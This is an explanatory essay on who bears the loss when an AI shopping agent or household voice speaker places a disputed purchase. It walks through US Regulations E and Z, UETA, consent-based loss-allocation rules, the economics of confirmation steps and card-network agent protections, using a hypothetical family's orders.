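AP2's stated purpose is to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide who is accountable, for example by comparing the signed mandate with the customer's complaint. Its designers don't claim that it gives anyone a refund. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, made a similar case for Verifiable Intent in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, saying that "everyone needs facts, not guesswork" when something goes wrong.

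That answer is fair, since a technical standard can't change the law on refunds, but the facts may help the shop more than they help Ana. After Cleo's order, the shop can produce a valid signature from Ana's phone, while Ana has only her own account of where she was. The signature could count against Ana, just as a spoken code that Cleo had overheard could.

Ana may also have trouble getting the records. AP2 lists the companies that might be able to produce each mandate in a dispute, such as the agent's provider, the merchant and the card network. It doesn't specify how long those companies must keep the mandates or how anyone retrieves them. A platform could fix much of this by sending Ana a readable copy of both mandates with every receipt. Goodwin advises companies to keep a retrievable record of what the consumer reviewed and when, and warns that "a voice prompt or checkbox is not enough".

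Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents of this kind to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the federal standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the agent's records to those of the shop and the payment service. Even with a complete chain, whether Ana gets her money back would depend on the law and any purchase guarantee.

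### The privacy cost

AP2 limits what each company learns. The shop sees the goods, while the payment companies see the amount, the payee and the card. The agent can withhold conditions that don't matter to a purchase, so the supermarket doesn't have to learn that Ana also approved a pharmacy. If there is a dispute, someone can use the hash to match the two mandates.

Adding the speaker's name would undo some of this, because the payment companies could learn which orders came from a nine-year-old, which days the carer works, and when Ben stopped living there. A shared record such as EMVCo's could expose more because it would track an instruction over months and across shops, although the draft would let only authorised parties retrieve it.

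A platform could avoid most of the exposure by withholding the name and sending the payment companies a random label, such as "household member 3". It could reveal who that was if Ana disputed the charge. It would also have to keep the conversation that led to the order, because a mandate contains only a structured version of the request. If Ana insists that she only asked the price of the console, her exact words are the best evidence available.

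The hardest decision is how long to keep the recording. Deleting it soon after the order protects everyone in the kitchen, including visitors who never agreed to be recorded. But if the recogniser mislabelled Cleo's voice as Ana's, the label would be evidence against Ana, and she couldn't test it without the recording. For $18 of groceries, a label and a transcript are enough. For the $600 console, it seems reasonable to keep the few seconds in which someone placed the order, and to delete them once the time for disputing the charge has passed.

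A log of who asked for what would let Ana check on Ben and the carer, but it would also help a partner who wanted to control the household's spending. The platform could show each person only their own entries and open the recordings only for a disputed order.

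## Settling a disputed purchase under present law

In the United States, whether Ana gets her money back depends partly on which kind of card the speaker has stored. Her card is a credit card, so a federal rule called Regulation Z would govern the dispute. If she had stored a debit card, Regulation E would apply instead. Both rules limit what a customer owes for an unauthorised payment, but they define "unauthorised" differently.

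### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers electronic payments from bank accounts and prepaid accounts. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. This definition does not include apparent authority, which helped issuers win most of the American credit-card cases.

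A large exception removes much of the apparent advantage that debit-card customers have over credit-card customers. Transfers generally don't count as unauthorised if they are made by someone to whom the consumer gave an access device, which is a card, code or other means of reaching her account that she can use to make transfers. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* lists PINs and telephone transfer codes as examples of access devices. It also makes the consumer fully liable if she gives a family member the device and permission to use it, and that person exceeds the permission.

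A customer can end the exception by telling her bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The exception also doesn't cover anyone who got the device from her through fraud or robbery, and a transfer that someone forces her to make at a cash machine counts as unauthorised. According to the CFPB, a customer who reads a confirmation code to a caller posing as her bank has not furnished an access device, because the caller tricked her.

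If the payment was unauthorised, what she owes depends on how quickly she reports it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets these limits:

| When she tells the bank | What she can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft of an access device | Up to $50 |
| After those two business days | Up to $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | As above for earlier transfers, plus the full amount of any made after the 60 days and before she reported |

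To charge her the higher amounts, the bank has to prove that the transfers after either deadline would not have happened if she had reported in time.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives an example. A thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer finds out that day but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer owes $50 of the first sum and $450 of the second, which brings her to the $500 limit. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150.

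A customer who misses the 60-day reporting deadline loses the cap on her liability only for transfers made after the 60 days, so a late report doesn't make her liable in full for the payment that appeared on the statement. People often misread this rule, and even the Consumer Bankers Association describes a customer's liability as uncapped if she misses the deadline.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits either. A customer who writes her PIN on her card has the same limits under Regulation E as one who memorises it.

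The $50 and $500 limits both apply to lost or stolen access devices. In BankersOnline's *Reg E Claim* (2008), a compliance adviser considered a customer who disputed payments but still had the card. Such a customer owes nothing for unauthorised payments unless they form a series that runs past the 60 days, so the customer's liability depends on whether the bank decides that the payments were unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the law puts the burden of proving authorisation on the bank. A bank may not meet that burden by proving only that Ana's card details were correct.

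### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and to zero for an online order made with card details alone. The issuer again has the burden of proving that the purchase was authorised, but unlike a debit-card bank, it can rely on apparent authority to do so.

An issuer that wants to hold Ana liable must first investigate. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, it may compare the charge with her past purchases, check where the goods went, and ask what she knows about the person who used the card. These checks work well against a distant thief but badly within a household, because Cleo's console would arrive at Ana's own address, perhaps from a shop she uses every week. The issuer may also ask for a police report, but it can't automatically reject the claim if Ana refuses to file one against her nine-year-old.

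Ana has a separate right to dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives late delivery, the wrong quantity and the wrong goods as examples. She doesn't have to contact the shop first, but the right doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods she has accepted.

This helps more with mistakes by a shop than with Cleo's order. Ana has a good claim if the shop sends the wrong console, but if it sends what Cleo asked for, Ana would have to argue that she never accepted it. The CFPB's example of non-acceptance is a customer who refuses goods because they did not match the contract, and this console would match. The rule also counts acceptance by a customer's "designee", so the shop might argue that Cleo accepted the console for Ana by opening the box, which would be a question of state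 law.

Goodwin expects some customers who merely regret an agent's choice to claim that they never accepted the purchase or that delivery failed. The issuer must credit a valid claim, but the merchant usually bears the loss.

Regulation E provides no equivalent right, because its list of errors doesn't include undelivered or unwanted goods. A debit-card customer has to rely on the card networks' own chargeback rules. The networks also promise customers zero liability for unauthorised payments, but that promise is of little use if the bank considers Cleo's order authorised.

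A credit-card holder can also raise most of the claims and defences she has against the shop against the card issuer, and these might include a minor's right to cancel. She must first have tried in good faith to settle with the shop, and she can withhold only what she still owes for the purchase. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. The console costs more than $50, but where an internet order "takes place" is another question for state law.

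### Whether the exceptions reach an agent

In June 2026 Goodwin called disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". In its reading, a customer who gives her card details to another person or to an AI agent bears the consequences unless she has told the bank that permission has ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. That January, the Consumer Bankers Association had called it unclear "at best" whether letting an AI agent use a card gives the agent authority under Regulation Z, and had left open whether it counts as furnishing an access device under Regulation E. The association's members would save money if customers bore these losses, so its doubts deserve some weight.

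FBT Gibbons also sees a problem with the existing categories. Under both regulations, a customer either authorised a particular payment or didn't, but someone who uses an agent may have given it general authority to spend without approving the disputed purchase.

The wording of Regulation E gives some support to both views. It defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. This seems to help Ana, because the access-device exception covers transfers by a *person* to whom she furnished the device. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it.

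Suppose Ana asks what the console costs and the agent buys it. If the agent is just her tool, no other person initiated the payment, so it can't be unauthorised. If she says the company behind the agent initiated it, the company does count as a person, but she willingly gave it her card details, so the exception probably applies. She seems to lose either way, which supports Goodwin's reading for cases where the agent itself makes the mistake.

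In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a bank lawyer, raises a possible argument for the customer. Lande imagines an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets, and asks whether its maker fraudulently induced the customer to hand over a card by implying that the agent would never do such a thing. That argument might work against a company that knew its claims were false, but an honest company whose product made a mistake has not normally committed fraud.

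Lande also points out that banks must correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. But a bank that sent the right amount to the shop the agent named could argue that the transfer was correct and only the purchase was wrong.

Cleo's order fits the definition more easily, because a natural person other than Ana started the purchase. The bank could still argue that the platform initiated the payment and that Ana had furnished the platform with her card. One of the CFPB's examples weakens this argument. A customer gives a payment company her debit-card details to use its mobile wallet, and a fraudster hacks into her phone and pays with the wallet. The CFPB treats the payment as unauthorised, even though the customer willingly gave the company her card details. It evidently considers who used the wallet as well as who held the details.

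Cleo didn't hack anything, so the bank could argue that the example doesn't apply here. It would then have to show that Ana had furnished an access device to Cleo. The speaker is the best candidate, since the definition of an access device includes any "other means of access" to an account. If a speaker with a stored debit card qualifies, the bank could argue that Ana furnished it to everyone she allowed to use it.

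Ana has the better argument. She let Cleo use the speaker for music, and the CFPB's comment on family members describes a customer who both furnishes a device and grants permission to make transfers. Leaving voice purchasing unprotected in a shared kitchen looks more like writing a PIN on a card, which is careless but doesn't increase her liability. The bank's reading would also make her responsible for a weekend visitor's purchases. Still, the exception itself mentions only furnishing the device, not granting permission, so a court could disagree.

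Goodwin's reading therefore seems right for most mistakes by Ana's own agent, but it doesn't settle Cleo's case. It concerns a user and the third party to whom she gave her credentials, and Cleo never received any. The reference to security procedures also seems out of place in a consumer dispute. Goodwin attributes their importance to state law on commercial payments and wire transfers.

Ana has a weaker case for disputing purchases by Ben or the carer than purchases by Cleo. She let Ben and the carer buy things through the speaker, so if it counts as an access device, she furnished it to them and would owe the full price of Ben's console or of the groceries the carer took home. If the purchase was made with a debit card, the bank wouldn't even have to show that Ben appeared to have permission to buy a console.

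The platform may have duties of its own. Under Regulation E, a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers counts as a financial institution, even if it isn't a bank, and must investigate errors that customers report. A wallet that issues virtual cards for an agent to use might qualify, but a shop that only stores Ana's card probably wouldn't. She may not know which kind of company she is dealing with, so it makes sense to report the payment to both the bank and the platform.

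### Contracts that software makes

Ana's dispute with the shop raises the separate question of whether she has a contract to buy the console at all. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by most states but not New York, deals with contracts made by software. It calls a program an electronic agent if someone uses it to start an action or respond to a message without a human reviewing each step.

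The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the Act allows two parties' electronic agents to make a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what the agents did. Ana therefore can't get out of a purchase just because no human looked at the order before the shop accepted it.

Under Section 10 of the Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the result if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly tell the other party about the error, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used it or benefited from it. The parties can't remove this right by contract.

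Suppose Ana means to order one console but says "two", and the seller's voice assistant places the order without repeating it. She could probably cancel the extra console under section 10. She would have difficulty if the assistant had asked "two consoles for $1,200, is that right?" and she had said yes, because she would have had a chance to correct the mistake. She would also have difficulty if she had used an independent agent to buy from a separate shop, because the section covers errors made in dealing with someone else's agent, and she would have made hers in dealing with her own.

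Section 10 doesn't fit Cleo's order, because Cleo made no error. She asked for a console and got one. Ana made no error in dealing with the agent either, since she wasn't in the room.

Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act. Either side can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. Ana could argue that ordering the console was Cleo's act. The shop could answer that the speaker was Ana's electronic agent, and that the Act's official comments treat such an agent as a tool of the person who employs it. But the Act doesn't specify whose tool a shared speaker is when one person owns the account and another gives the order, so general contract and agency law has to settle that question.

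Ana could win against the shop and lose against her bank, or the reverse. If she has no contract with the shop, it should take back the console and return her money, even if the bank was right to treat the payment as authorised. If the bank refunds the payment as unauthorised, the shop may still argue that she owes it $600.

### Cleo orders the console

Suppose Cleo tells the speaker to buy the $600 console while Ana is at work. Cleo has no permission to buy anything and has never bought anything before, and Ana has given her no card or code. Ana finds the box on Thursday evening, leaves it sealed, offers to return it and calls her bank the same night. The shop refuses to cancel the sale.

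With a debit card, the bank should work through these questions:

1. Did Ana actually permit the purchase? If she did, she owes $600. She didn't.
2. Did she benefit from it? If she did, the payment wasn't unauthorised. She has left the console in its box and is trying to return it, so she can say that she received nothing of value.
3. Did she furnish an access device to Cleo? If she did, she owes $600, unless she had already told the bank that Cleo could not make transfers. On the better reading, letting Cleo play music on the speaker doesn't count.
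4. Was an access device lost or stolen? If not, Ana owes nothing for this payment. If the bank can show that one was, she owes at most $50, because she reported the purchase the day she found out.

With a credit card, the path is shorter:

1. Did Cleo have actual, implied or apparent authority? If she did, Ana owes $600. Ana has never allowed or paid for an order from Cleo, so an issuer would have little to point to except the open speaker.
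2. Did Ana benefit? If she did, the use wasn't unauthorised. The answer is the same as with the debit card.
3. Did anyone present the card or use another sufficient means of identifying the cardholder? If only stored details were used, Ana owes nothing. Otherwise she owes up to $50.

The likely result changes if we alter one fact at a time:

| What changes | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
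| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Ana had shared the spoken code with Cleo | Probably $600 | Probably $600 if she shared it for shopping |
| Ana kept the console | $600 | $600 |
| Ana reported it 70 days after the statement | $0 for the console, but perhaps the full price of anything Cleo bought after day 60 | $0 if she hasn't paid, but she loses the billing-error procedure |

A spoken purchase code closely resembles the telephone transfer codes that the CFPB lists as access devices. If Ana gave Cleo the code, even for one $5 purchase, the debit-card exception probably applies. Ana could argue that the code only unlocks the platform's shopping feature and that the stored card provides the access to her account, but the definition of an access device also includes combinations of cards and codes.

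How Cleo learned the code matters. If she overheard it, Ana did not furnish it and was at most careless. If Ana gave it to her because Cleo said she needed it to play a song, Ana could argue that Cleo obtained it by fraud. A judge might hesitate to call a nine-year-old's fib fraud, but the CFPB's example of the false bank employee has the same structure.

With a credit card, sharing the code is evidence of permission but doesn't settle the case. If Ana shared it so that Cleo could shop, then under the commentary, Ana is liable even when Cleo exceeds that permission. If Ana shared it for some other reason, she has a better argument against liability than she would with a debit card.

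Ana could most easily lose the dispute by keeping the console. Once she lets Cleo play with it, or puts it away for Cleo's birthday, she has benefited by receiving something she might otherwise have had to buy. Benefits other than the goods can also count. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case, *Citibank v. Gifesman*, in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his credit-card account. The court held that he could not claim unauthorised use because he had benefited from the arrangement. Keeping the console would also undermine any claim that Ana hadn't accepted it.

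The 70-day delay costs Ana less than many customers would expect. Suppose the bank sent the statement showing the console on March 1 and Ana called on May 10. With a debit card, she still owes nothing for the console, because the payment came before the 60-day deadline passed. Even if the bank counted an overheard code as a stolen device, she would owe only $50, because Cleo bought the console before Ana learned of any theft. But if Cleo had ordered another console on day 65, Ana could owe the full $600 for it if the bank proved that an earlier call would have prevented the purchase.

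The delay does mean Ana loses her right to the normal investigation. According to the CFPB, a bank that receives notice after the 60 days no longer has to follow the error-resolution procedure, though it must still apply the liability limits before charging the customer for an unauthorised transfer. It must also extend the deadlines if Ana had a good reason for the delay, such as a hospital stay. In that case, Ben could have called the bank for her.

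With a credit card, she can no longer use the billing-error procedure once she misses the 60-day deadline, but the separate protection against unauthorised use still applies. An issuer that still wants the $600 must investigate her claim. But if she has already paid the bill, she might be unable to recover the money in Pennsylvania, because the Third Circuit takes the view that this protection doesn't entitle her to reimbursement.

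### What Ana should do, and by when

Ana should act in this order:

1. On the day she finds out, she should switch off voice purchasing, change the spoken code and ask the shop to cancel the order. She should leave the box sealed and save the agent's history, the receipt and any recording before they disappear.
2. She should call the bank or card issuer the same day, and in any case within two business days. She should say that Cleo placed the order without permission and may not use the card again. She shouldn't pretend that a stranger did it, because a customer who acts with fraudulent intent has no protection. She should also report the payment to the platform.
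3. If she used a debit card, the bank may ask her to confirm her report in writing within ten business days of the call. She should do this even if she thinks the call was enough, because the bank may otherwise withhold temporary credit.
4. If she used a credit card, she should also write to the issuer at the address it gives for billing errors. The letter must arrive within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the charge. If the issuer collects her payments automatically, it needs the letter at least three business days before the next payment to leave out the disputed amount.

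The two business days don't include the day she learned of the loss or theft. If she found out at 6 p.m. on a Friday and her bank treats Saturday as a business day, she would have until the end of Monday. If the bank serves customers on Saturday but doesn't do its back-office work that day, Saturday doesn't count, and she would have until the end of Tuesday.

After Ana reports a debit-card payment, the bank must investigate promptly and can't make her contact the shop first. It normally has ten business days, according to *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for debit-card purchases from merchants, if it temporarily credits her account, though it may hold back up to $50. The bank also can't dismiss her claim just because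 she has bought from the same shop before, which helps a family that orders from one store every week. The CFPB found in 2019 that a bank had broken the rules by rejecting claims for that reason.

A credit-card issuer has 30 days to acknowledge her letter and two complete billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile she can withhold the $600, and the issuer can't try to collect it or report her as delinquent for not paying it. She still has to pay the rest of the bill. If the issuer credits her account and the deadline passes, it can't take the money back even if the shop later produces a signed mandate. It can reverse the credit only to prevent a double refund, for example if the shop has also repaid her.

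## Choosing who should bear the loss

Under current U.S. law, whether Ana recovers the $60 can depend on which kind of card the speaker charged, what she let Cleo do last month and whether anyone kept the goods. Lawmakers or card networks could choose a simpler rule. They could make the account holder pay, make the issuer pay the amount above a small cap, make the platform pay unless it obtained express informed consent, or make the merchant pay through a chargeback, which reverses a card payment.

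In *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987), Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin proposed judging such rules by who can spread a loss most easily, who can prevent it most cheaply, and how much the rule costs to enforce. In a household, these criteria favor different parties. A bank can spread a $60 loss over millions of customers, but it can't hear who gave the order. Although Ana can't redesign the speaker, she knows Cleo better than any company does.

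### One $60 order under two legal tests

The app-store cases turned on what the platform did to obtain consent. Apparent authority turns on what the account holder did to create an appearance of permission. The same order of game credits can therefore come out differently:

| What happened | Did the platform obtain Ana's consent? | Did Ana make it look as if Cleo had permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana left the factory settings alone, and the speaker bought the credits without asking her | No | Probably not |
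| Ana had let Cleo buy credits several times and paid the bills, and the speaker bought these without asking her | No | Probably |
| The speaker sent the item and price to Ana's locked phone, and Cleo approved them with a code she had secretly learned | No, but it used a step designed to reach Ana | Probably not |

If Ana had paid for Cleo's earlier credits, the FTC could fault the platform for billing her without asking, and a court could still hold that she owed her card issuer the $60. These decisions would be consistent, because the FTC would be judging the platform's conduct and the court would be judging Ana's. But Ana can't sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, so she would lose the $60 unless the FTC won refunds.

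When Cleo uses a secretly learned code, Ana has given no permission, and the platform has done roughly what the Apple order requires. Neither test makes it obvious who should pay, so the result depends on how lawmakers word the rule. The platform pays if the rule requires Ana's actual consent, but someone else pays if a well-designed request for consent is enough.

### Leaving the loss with the account holder

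Some American banks have been moving towards this rule. Since November 24, 2026, Wells Fargo may treat a request made through an outside AI tool as if it came directly from the customer, according to its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. Customers who let another person use their accounts are also responsible for what that person does, even through the bank's own AI tools. Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankerna* that several of the largest American banks tightened their terms within a short time while building their own assistants.

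The argument for sparing the banks is that the customer chose the agent and the bank doesn't run it. A further argument applies in a home, where Ana decides who lives with her or works for her, can add a code, and can ask Ben for the money. This is fairly persuasive when the buyer is Ben or the carer, whom she trusted with some purchases, but much less so when it is a visitor who talked to a speaker with factory settings.

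These terms may matter less than they seem to. They cover online and mobile banking, so they may not apply to a card stored with a shopping platform. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, voids any agreement in which a customer waives her rights under it, so a bank can't use its terms to make Ana pay for a transfer that the Act counts as unauthorised. It might still cite them as evidence that she gave somebody access. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that in early December regulators were looking at whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair.

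The main drawback of this rule is that the platform would earn money from wrong orders and bear none of the loss. It could leave voice purchasing on by default and wait for families to find the setting. Apple was in a similar position when it kept 30% of what children spent. The platform would have a reason to be careful, because some families would switch off voice purchasing after one bad bill, but only if they noticed the charge and blamed the speaker.

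In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), legal scholar Noam Kolt argues more generally that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as monitoring and incentives, may work poorly on AI systems that act very quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Ana can question the carer about a strange order, but she is much less likely to find out why the speaker accepted it.

### Making the issuer pay above a small cap

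American law already applies this rule to unauthorised payments, and many banks go further. Wells Fargo, for example, promises not to hold customers responsible for unauthorised debit and credit card transactions that they report promptly.

The best evidence for a cap comes from the history of cards. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 Act's limits on liability with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. A similar cap might persuade families to try purchasing agents, and it would spare most of them from proving how a child placed an order.

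Issuers would respond by screening more closely for suspicious orders, but they have little information to judge them by. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An issuer in that position may refuse agent payments. Wells Fargo has reserved the right to block some outside AI tools, and major banks are already trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

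If Ana's losses are capped at $50, she bears the whole cost of a single $40 order, and the issuer has no financial reason to prevent it. A cap of zero would give the issuer that reason, but it would also make false claims more attractive.

Suppose Ana orders the $600 console herself, keeps it, and tells the issuer that Cleo ordered it. If her liability is capped at $50 with no other condition, she gets the console for $50. The benefit requirement in current law makes this fraud harder. An issuer could also require the family to return the goods. That works for a sealed console, but Cleo's credits may be used up within minutes, leaving an honest parent with nothing to return.

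### Making the platform pay unless it obtained consent

This rule would turn the FTC's reasoning in the app-store cases into a right to a refund. The platform receives the voice input, writes the prompt and chooses the default settings, so it can prevent many wrong orders at low cost. It can also spread the remaining losses over all its customers.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a related argument about AI in general. Because an AI program has no intentions, they argue, the law should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that use it. A platform then couldn't escape liability by claiming that its software never meant to overcharge anyone. This doesn't settle a household dispute, because Ana and the platform are both using the agent. Someone still has to decide whether Ana was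 more careless in leaving the speaker in the kitchen than the platform was in letting it accept orders from anyone who spoke.

A platform that had to pay would ask for confirmation more often and would have a reason to learn which voices it confuses. It might also try to avoid paying by asking Ana during setup to agree that anyone in the room may buy anything, then using that one tap to defend every later charge. The rule would therefore have to exclude open-ended approvals like this one.

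Families could abuse this rule in the same way as the issuer rule. The platform is better placed to catch them because it may have a recording and a voice score. But it would hold the evidence in a dispute about its own money, and could produce the recording only when that helped its case. A fair version of the rule would give Ana the same records and make the platform pay if it had lost them.

### Sending the loss to the merchant

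Chargebacks already make shops bear the loss on many disputed payments. Card networks offer chargeback rights beyond what federal law requires, and the Consumer Bankers Association presents them as one of the benefits that merchants' card fees pay for. The customer gets her money back without suing anyone, and the bank usually doesn't bear the loss. Shops can prevent some wrong orders by refusing agents that don't supply a signed mandate or a fresh confirmation.

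A grocer that delivered exactly what the agent ordered doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. If shops had to bear the loss, they would probably raise prices a little or turn away agents they don't know. A $600 loss would be harder for small shops to absorb than for large ones, because they have fewer orders to spread it over.

The seller's loss also depends on the product. When a family disputes groceries it has eaten, the shop loses the food and the payment. When Cleo's parents dispute $60 of game credits, the game company loses the sale, but it spent almost nothing to create the credits. A chargeback is therefore a much better remedy for Cleo's order than for Ben's. The game company might also cancel unspent credits, which would limit false claims. It shouldn't be allowed to retaliate by closing the account, as Epic did to customers who disputed charges.

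When Amazon sells from its own stock, the merchant rule and the platform rule put the loss on the same company. The two rules give different results when an agent buys from another seller.

### Who has a reason to ask for confirmation

The rules on who bears a loss affect a platform's decisions. Suppose people place 10,000 orders a month through an agent, each order costs $40, and the wrong person places 0.5% of them. Those 50 orders add up to a monthly loss of $2,000.

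A five-second confirmation would take up 50,000 seconds of users' time each month, or about 14 hours, worth $278 at $20 an hour. If it stops 80% of the wrong orders, it prevents $1,600 of losses, so on these figures the platform should add it.

Whether the platform will add the extra step depends on its own costs. Suppose it earns a 10% commission on each sale, keeps that commission even when somebody else bears the loss, and finds that the step makes 1% of rightful customers give up. The platform would then lose about $398 in commission on abandoned orders and another $160 on the 40 wrong orders the step stops.

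| Rule | Effect on the platform of adding the step | Who else gains |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder pays | Loses $558 a month | Account holders avoid $1,600 of wrong charges |
| Issuer pays above $50 | Loses $558 | Account holders, because every $40 order is below the cap |
| Platform pays | Gains $1,042 | Account holders avoid the trouble of claiming |
| A separate merchant pays | Loses $558 | The merchant avoids up to $1,600 of chargebacks |

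Only the platform rule gives the platform a direct reason to add a confirmation step, unless the platform is also the merchant. Under the merchant rule, a large shop could refuse orders that lack a confirmation, and a platform that wanted to sell its goods would have to comply. With a cap of zero, issuers would save the $1,600 and could afford to pay the platform its $558. But thousands of issuers are unlikely to negotiate separately with every platform, so a card network would have to make the step mandatory.

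The answer changes with the price of the order, because a confirmation takes five seconds whatever Cleo buys:

| Price of each order | Loss prevented each month | Cost of users' time | Issuers' saving with a $50 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $80 | $278 | $0 |
| $18 | $720 | $278 | $0 |
| $40 | $1,600 | $278 | $0 |
| $60 | $2,400 | $278 | $400 |
| $600 | $24,000 | $278 | $22,000 |

One confirmation takes user time worth about 2.8 cents and prevents an average loss of 0.4% of the price (0.005 × 0.8), so it is worth having when the order costs more than about $7. For $2 orders, the platform rule would produce too many questions. The platform would add the step because it would save $80 in refunds and lose only about $28 in commission, even though the step would take customer time worth $278. This is a version of Commissioner Wright's objection to the Apple settlement, and it holds for small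 purchases. A platform could avoid most of the annoyance by skipping the question for cheap orders and asking only once the day's total passed a limit.

These figures depend on the invented 0.5% rate. At $40 an order, the confirmation is worth its cost if the wrong person places more than about one order in 1,150. A woman who lives alone will rarely reach that rate, but a family with three children might exceed it over a weekend. The calculation also treats the full price of every wrong order as a loss, though the family might eat the groceries or return the console. If only a fifth of the price is wasted, the confirmation is worthwhile for orders above about $35, which still includes Cleo's credits and the console but not the $18 of groceries.

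### American Express's promise

In April 2026 American Express announced what it called the industry's first protection for purchases made by registered agents. The protection is a voluntary version of the issuer rule, and it covers some mistakes that Ana would probably have to pay for under current law. American Express issues the cards, runs the network and handles payments for merchants, so it can offer this without first persuading other companies.

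American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes a protection for purchases by AI agents that will apply to credit cards the company issues in the United States. The agent must be registered and must send American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated. If the agent then buys something different, American Express will cover the full price and other reasonable charges, but the customer must first start a return with the shop if possible. The company may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective, such as an order for the "best" jacket, or if the claim is fraudulent.

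The company said the protection would come "in the future", and in April it was still developing its system for registering agents. It also reserved the right to change the terms.

The published terms contain nothing about orders from other people in the home, so Ana's position would depend on what she had approved. If she authenticated $40 of groceries and Cleo persuaded the agent to buy $60 of credits, Ana could argue that the protection applies because the purchase differed from her intent. If Cleo approved the credits on Ana's phone, the record would match the purchase and there would be no agent error to cover. The same would be true if Ana approved "food up to $40" and the carer took the food home.

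The conditions guard sensibly against a family that wants a refund while keeping the goods, because the customer has to attempt a return and American Express compares the order with a record. Merchants may also share the contents of the cart to help resolve disputes, Luke Gebb of American Express told Digital Commerce 360 (2026). The promise does less to improve the agents, because American Express pays for their mistakes. An agent's maker loses money only if American Express makes it contribute or stops accepting its agent's orders.

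### Private rules or new law

The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that the industry consider extending this kind of arrangement through private network rules that would bind developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. Card networks' rules already supplement federal law in a similar way. The association suggested this partly because it thought in January 2026 that federal action was unlikely in the short term. Its *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI* stresses that the white paper doesn't call for immediate new regulation.

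A network can change its rules faster than Congress can pass a law, and it can require thousands of companies to use the same confirmation step. But its rules bind only the companies that use the network. The association warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), which may lack the protections that cards offer. The companies that write private rules also have reason to move losses onto people who have no say in those rules, such as Ana. The association has also urged members of Congress to apply existing financial rules to companies that aren't banks, which would address part of this gap.

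NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia set out their own principles on September 22. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), they warned that agents may enter a customer's card details directly into websites or steer the customer towards payment methods with weaker protection. They reported that consumers are unsure what protection they have and whom to contact about a bad purchase. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a payment, explain how agents decide, and protect customers' data.

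None of those proposals determines who pays. The banks also asked for an auditable record of what the customer told the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such a record would help an honest bank decide correctly. It would also help a bank refuse Ana's claim if it named only the account holder and not the person who spoke.

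GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies, thinks existing law can already allocate liability and that the missing part is proof of delegated authority. Its work on identity systems gives it an interest in that conclusion. Better proof would settle many disputes about what Ana approved, but not the case of the secretly learned code, where everybody may agree on the facts and still disagree about who should lose the $60.

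In June, Representative Bill Foster said he worried whether there was enough legal certainty for payments that go wrong because of an agent, as quoted in the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

British regulators have so far relied mainly on existing law. The Competition and Markets Authority warned in March that agents could steer people towards worse deals, and noted that consumer law applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision, according to *UK Regulator Warns AI Agents May Exploit Consumers, Not Protect Them* (2026). That rule would make it harder for a platform to blame its software, but it wouldn't determine whether Cleo had Ana's authority.

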